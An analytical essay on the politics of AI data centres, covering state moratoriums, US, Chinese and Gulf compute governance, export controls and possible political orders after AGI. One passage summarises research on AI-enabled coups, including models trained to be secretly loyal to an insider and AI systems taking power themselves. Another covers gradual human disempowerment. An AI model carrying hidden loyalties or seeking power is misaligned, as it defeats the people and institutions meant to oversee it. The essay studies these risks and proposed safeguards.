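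The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, can probably extend the pause by executive order, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). She needs the legislature to end tax breaks or give communities more say. Republicans still control the state Senate, but some of them also want restrictions. A majority of senators support a Republican bill on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks, though it would take effect only in September 2027. Hinojosa doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

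A GLJ Research analyst estimates in a note to clients that her victory immediately put about 13 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. He thinks projects with neither would probably move to Louisiana or Oklahoma, or never be built (quoted in Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*).

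Goldman Sachs expects temporary halts that could affect 45% of planned US data center capacity, according to The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. Suppose developers were adding 20 gigawatts a year, and states responsible for 45% of that stopped all construction for a year. The country would end up 9 gigawatts behind, or about five months of building. The delay would be shorter if some projects moved to other states, and longer if the halted projects couldn't find power or builders when the halt ended.

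### The United States, China and the Gulf

American companies choose their own projects, with support from the federal government. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, and President Trump has ordered agencies to speed up permits and offer federal land. State tax breaks have also helped, though Ohio and Illinois suspended theirs in 2026.

China's central government has more control over where data centres go. In 2022 it launched a plan called East Data, West Computing and chose eight regions as national computing hubs. Several are in the north and west, where land and renewable power are plentiful. It wanted the hubs to have 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and new data centres there to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. Local governments and companies then built the sites.

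Planning made it easier to find electricity but did not ensure that anyone would use the machines. Chinese media reported in 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle, partly because local officials had backed projects with few customers. Much of the loss in China would fall on local governments and state-owned firms, whereas an American company that made this mistake would lose its investors' money.

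In the Gulf, a few state-controlled companies supply money, land and power together. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought into American AI companies and data centres. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building a campus planned for five gigawatts, with OpenAI as a main user of the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which has similar plans. The rulers can commit money quickly without having to win local votes, but they can't make the chips.

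| | United States | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the project | Hyperscalers and AI developers | Companies and local governments, within a national plan | State-controlled companies |
| Main source of money | Company profits, then private lenders | Companies, local governments and state banks | Oil and gas wealth |
| Scarcest input | Grid connections | Advanced chips | Permission to import chips |
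| Who can refuse | Voters, courts, regulators and lenders | Central ministries | Rulers and the US government |

The United States affects the other two systems through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under a rule of January 2026, officials consider applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The quantity sold to China can't exceed half of what American customers buy, and the US government takes 25% of the value. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits under the rule.

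In 2025 China's government also told companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips and required state-funded data centres to use Chinese ones, so China's small share of the world's compute isn't entirely due to American controls. The controls don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries.

The Gulf depends more directly on American approval. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, each company's allowance would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the power planned for the campus in Abu Dhabi. US officials can therefore stop most of a Gulf project by withholding licences, but they have no comparable way to make a county in Ohio accept a data centre.

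### Steering and vetoes

In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters chose to restrict data centres. Voters there can keep chips out of Joliet, but they can't decide that the chips should be used to design medicines instead of ranking advertisements. The hyperscalers' budgets largely determine how many chips the world buys, and their contracts determine who uses them. So a few firms already steer where chips go, although they respond to customers and to each other.

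State and local vetoes may even strengthen the hyperscalers. A hyperscaler can send its chips to another of its sites, while a developer with one unfinished campus may go bankrupt. The day after the election, shares in two smaller data-centre companies, Core Scientific and Iren, fell by about 12%. National Law Review reports that data centres with power and approvals appear to be gaining value, because new limits protect them from competition. Most of the data centres that hold AI chips belong to the hyperscalers or serve them.

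But voters and regulators have considerable power over who pays. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company can accept a much higher power price and still want to build. Regulators can therefore probably charge data centres the full cost of new lines and power stations without losing many projects. For the same reason, generous tax breaks are harder to justify.

Lenders could have a wider effect than any state. A company can avoid a Texas moratorium by moving to Oklahoma, but if lenders stop trusting AI companies to pay their rent, financing becomes scarce in every state. Lenders had little power over construction while the hyperscalers funded it from profits, but they are gaining more as the hyperscalers need more outside money.

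Congress could also restrict data centres nationwide. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres (McGuireWoods, 2026). If it became law, companies could no longer avoid restrictions by moving to another state, and they would need export licences to send their best chips to the Gulf. But Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majority in each house that they would need to override him on their own.

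## Political orders that could follow

Voters in Joliet could restrict data centres because governments still need people's votes, taxes and cooperation. If computing did all the work, governments could get their revenue from machines, and leaders might need far fewer people to carry out their orders. The result could be a state that is funded by compute and neglects its citizens, or rule by the few people who command the AI systems. Control could also stay spread among many owners, companies and voters, or the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

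### A state that lives on compute

Governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Suppose a state taxes all income at 30%, and spending 5 units on schooling raises people's lifetime wages by 30. The state collects 9 in extra tax, a net gain of 4. If machines do most of the work and the same schooling raises wages by only 10, the state collects 3 and loses 2. Spending the 5 units on power lines that let data centres earn another 30 would still bring a net gain of 4. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop spending on schools.

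Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AGI to lower the return on nearly all spending on people. They compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money or could remove them from power. With AGI, people would earn them far less. Rulers could also become harder to remove, since cheap surveillance would reveal a revolt early and autonomous drones could put it down. A government that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that didn't.

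They expect the problem to be worse than with oil. An oil state has some reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, and it still needs people to extract the oil.

Oil states, however, have differed widely in how they treat their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources in 1995–2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that such rulers can return to repression later,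 and that AI could make revolt hopeless.

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have their institutions in place when AGI arrived.

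The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubt that oil causes autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argue that comparing oil states with other states at one moment can mislead, because a country may have been autocratic before it found oil. They instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800. On average, countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil, gas and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

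Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil made autocracies less likely to become democracies only after governments had taken control of their oil industries. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. A resource may therefore strengthen a ruler only if the ruler receives the money from it.

On that reading, the resource curse should be strongest where the state owns the compute, as it does in the Gulf through state-controlled companies. In the United States, private companies own most of it, so they would gain power first and the government would depend on taxing them. The research on oil also provides little evidence on whether a new source of revenue can destroy an established democracy, which is the case that matters most for AI.

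Elections are the main difficulty for Drago and Laine's argument. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who pay little tax on work but vote in large numbers. A government that has to win elections will build schools that voters want even if the schools lose money. Their prediction therefore depends on whether elections would survive once citizens had little else to bargain with.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. AI contributes very little so far. If all of OpenAI's $40 billion in annualised revenue were profit, the 21% US corporate tax would raise $8.4 billion, less than 0.2% of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government collects each year.

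### Rule by those who command the systems

Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs help from people who can refuse to give it. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might remove this safeguard.

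In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Second, someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If the company used that model to build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty and still have it when governments and armies bought them. Third, a small group could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

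A few people could direct a very large number of AI workers without asking anyone else to take part. On the assumptions used earlier for inference, one H100 generates about 500 tokens a second. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents could therefore run about 17 million copies of a model, each generating 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read. The US federal government employs fewer than four million civilians and active soldiers. This comparison doesn't measure ability, and OpenAI needs many of its chips for research.

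The evidence for this order is indirect. Coups have been common, and elected leaders have dismantled courts and legislatures from within, but nobody has yet used AI to replace the people a coup requires. No developer seems close to sole access, since four each used the equivalent of at least a million H100s in December 2025. But one developer could quickly pull ahead if its models sped up its research much more than rivals' models sped up theirs. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the concentration of the world economy and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great harm.

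Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on checks before such systems exist. They propose that models refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and that military systems refuse illegal orders. Auditors would test models for secret loyalties, and developers would secure the models well enough that no insider could alter one unnoticed. Armies would buy from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model couldn't control all their weapons. Developers would also share their strongest systems with several independent organisations.

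Most of these checks limit the people who would have to adopt them. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to them in advance, because none can be sure of ending up in charge. That argument weakens as one company or government pulls ahead, so the checks are easier to introduce while several rivals are roughly level.

Anyone who tried to seize power through AI would also have to trust the AI systems. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seized power this way couldn't easily use people to control the systems at the same time, which would make it easy for the systems to take power themselves. This should deter a careful plotter, but someone who expected a rival to act first might take the risk.

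### Control that stays with many

Power stays divided when each organisation needs something that only others can provide, as AI developers now need chips, loans, permits and customers. Citizens would also have some power if many of them owned shares in the companies, or if a public fund did. This order requires that no organisation gets far enough ahead to stop needing the others.

The best case for expecting it comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, named after their 2025 essay, they argue for treating AI like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and deployment takes many steps that employers, regulators and courts can influence.

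Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Researchers first develop a language model, then a company builds a code editor around it, then individuals use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, software adapts closely to each person. Each stage has its own speed limit. People learn new tools slowly, and organisations and laws change even more slowly. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI system couldn't escape such limits by improving its own design, because they come from outside the system.

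Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that technical progress is a poor guide to social change. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. His technical predictions proved very accurate, but his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models until GPT-5 began choosing them automatically, nearly a year after the first was released. Adoption has been faster since then, judging by OpenAI's revenue, which tripled in the year to August 2026.

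*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, questions the comparison because people moved to work that needed brains when machines replaced muscle power, and it's unclear where they would go if machines replaced brainpower too.

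Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the world they describe, which is as hard to foresee as computers were at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Institutions might therefore absorb AI for decades and still fail once machines could do nearly all work. People could use those decades to widen ownership, while employers and governments still needed their labour. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so slow adoption gives institutions time, but people still have to use it.

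### An economy that grows without serving people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines that scientists learn to scan human brains and run them as programs, which he calls ems. Copying an em is cheap, so wages fall. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $10, it pays to make more copies until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. The economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary people can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments.

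Hanson bases his forecast of rapid growth partly on history. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years with farming and every 15 years with industry. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence about the size of a third, and nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Hanson's economy would at least serve the emulated brains, or ems, if they have experiences and count as people.

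*Ascended Economy?*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, keeps Hanson's capable machines and fast growth but drops the human-like minds. Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its shareholders want to retire in comfort, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with more profitable machines, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and nobody involved wants anything outside the business.

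A smaller example shows how such an economy could sustain itself. One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand indefinitely even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. National accounts would show rapid growth. Alexander doesn't know whether a whole economy could form such a loop, and he expects superintelligent AI to arrive before one could develop.

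*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a closed loop. It argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. As machines replace workers, officials and artists, each system loses a reason to serve people. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

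People might stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Almost all economic activity could eventually go into AI operations, including "building vast computing infrastructure" for purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities hard to afford. Human consumption would then be the use that gives way under the displacement test.

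The paper draws more on mechanisms and historical parallels than on measurements. It relies heavily on competition to explain why people would go along with the change.

### Races that nobody would choose

A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to push companies into handing more control to machines, even if their managers would prefer to keep it. Expectations add to the pressure. If students expect machines to do legal work within ten years, fewer will train as lawyers, and the shortage will make the machines more attractive.

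Competition can also raise spending on computing above what the competitors themselves would choose together. A standard model of a contest, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, shows how. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, such as control of a new market, and

chance of winning = own spending / total spending

If a firm spends x and its rivals spend X in total, it expects to gain

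x × V / (x + X) − x

The firm increases its spending until one more unit would raise its expected prize by only one unit, which happens when V × X / (x + X)² = 1. With n identical firms, each spends V × (n − 1) / n², and together they spend V × (n − 1) / n. Five firms competing for a prize of 100 therefore spend 16 each, or 80 in total.

| What the five firms do | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
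|---|---|---|
| All spend 16 | 20% each | 4 each |
| All spend 8 | 20% each | 12 each |
| One spends 16, the others 8 | 33% for the high spender, 17% for each of the others | 17.3 for the high spender, 8.7 for each of the others |

All five would be better off spending 8, but each could gain by breaking the agreement. Competition law may also forbid companies from agreeing to build less, in which case a government would have to set the limit.

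The model exaggerates the waste, because spending in it only determines which firm wins. Real data centres also provide services, and competition between their owners can lower prices for everyone else. No one knows how much of today's spending comes from what Drago and Laine call a "trillion-dollar arms race", but companies would build many data centres even without rivals, because customers pay to use them.

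Races between states can be more expensive because the loser may be harmed as well as missing the prize. Suppose two states compete for an advantage that is worth 100 to the winner and leaves the loser 300 worse off. The difference between winning and losing is 400, and in the same model each state spends a quarter of that. Together they spend 200, twice what the advantage is worth to the winner. No government above them can enforce a limit, and each may find it hard to check how the other is using its data centres.

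History suggests that rivalry between states is the most likely way for computing to take more than half of a rich country's output. The Second World War led several countries to spend more than half of their output on the military, which no population would have chosen in peacetime. Those governments had to keep people fed because they needed workers and soldiers. A state with automated factories and weapons would have less reason to feed its people, and a race to build computing could last longer than a war.

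### Whether owners, consumers and the law stay in charge

Alexander's main reply to his own scenario is that every purchase should trace back to something a person wanted, because the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. Ownership also traces back to people. One fund may own another, but people put in the original money and can claim the profits, so nobody has a reason to finance a loop of companies that serves no one.

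The figures support this reply for now. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and has been fairly stable.

Alexander answers that purposes can drift as they pass through many companies. If each company in a chain of a hundred does 99% of what the one before it wants, only 37% of the original purpose survives (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 95%, almost nothing survives. He cites traders who considered building floating platforms halfway between New York and London to gain a fraction of a second, and says he isn't sure whose needs that would meet. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected, but a company that stops serving its customers usually loses them.

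Reinvestment is a more serious problem for the reply. Suppose the law let an automated company own itself, and such companies started with 0.1% of all capital. If they reinvested everything they earned at a 20% return while people reinvested half, the companies would own half of all capital in about 80 years. At a 100% return, as might occur if the economy doubled every year, it would take 24 years. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because people would consume part of their income while the companies consumed nothing.

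A law requiring every company to have a human owner would prevent this outcome. But people can produce much the same pattern of spending while they own everything, by letting automated funds reinvest most of their income in more computing. The owners could stop at any time, though in a race any owner who stopped would fall behind the others.

Governments might not be able to enforce such laws. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing service that runs as a program and pays whoever provides its computing power, so a government could stop it only by arresting every driver and passenger. But large-scale computing is much easier to find and stop, because officials can refuse it power, permits and chips.

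The harder problem is whether officials would want to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Giving the state more power to redistribute income may also shift the problem to the state. Drago and Laine warn of a situation in which citizens depend on state payments but the state no longer depends on their taxes.

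Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people usually organise against changes that threaten them. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do. The expectation of advanced AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity, and it could slow AI down, stop it or send countries in different directions.

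The votes against data centres support Jedlička's argument, since Americans mobilised while AI was still contributing little to unemployment or government revenue. But local votes on construction don't affect the choices that most worry Kulveit and colleagues, such as how much authority a bank or ministry gives its AI systems. Organisations make these choices internally, without a vote, and each may look like a sensible way to save money.

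Gradual disempowerment is therefore more plausible as a description of pressures than as a forecast of their outcome. An economy with no human purpose is the least likely of these outcomes in the near future, because owners can still collect profits and governments can still cut off electricity.

### What would tell the orders apart

A high income share of compute would fit all four orders. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes a "power shift" index, the fraction of national income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. Yet that fraction could reach 80% in a democracy that taxed the income and shared it out, or under a dictator who kept it. Other observations separate the orders better:

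| Order | What would favour it | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| State that lives on compute | Taxes and profits from AI replace taxes on wages, while spending per person on schools and health falls | Taxes on companies were 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022 |
| Rule by a few | One developer or government gets far ahead, and armies and police use AI that acts without human consent | Four developers each used at least a million H100 equivalents in December 2025 |
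| Control by many | Courts, voters and customers change how companies use AI, and more people own shares | Voters passed 40 of 41 local data-centre measures, but the richest 1% of US households own 54% of public shares |
| Growth without people | Household spending falls as a share of GDP and doesn't recover, while sales between automated companies rise | Household spending is about 70% of US GDP |

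Several of these political orders could exist together. A Gulf monarchy could live on income from compute that a few people controlled, and the United States could keep free elections while automated funds reinvested most of its income. The 2026 figures best fit control by many, but most of them would look the same in the early years of any of the four orders.

A fall in household spending is particularly hard to interpret, because it would also accompany a building drive that later made everyone richer. What people receive when the building slows would help show whether this was the case. Public payments suggest control by many if they rise with output and courts can enforce them. If a ruler can withdraw them, they suggest a state that no longer needs its citizens.

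Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. US national accounts don't yet separate AI from other computing, so the start of such a shift would be hard to see in official figures. Companies know which decisions they have handed over to AI, and governments could require them to report those decisions.
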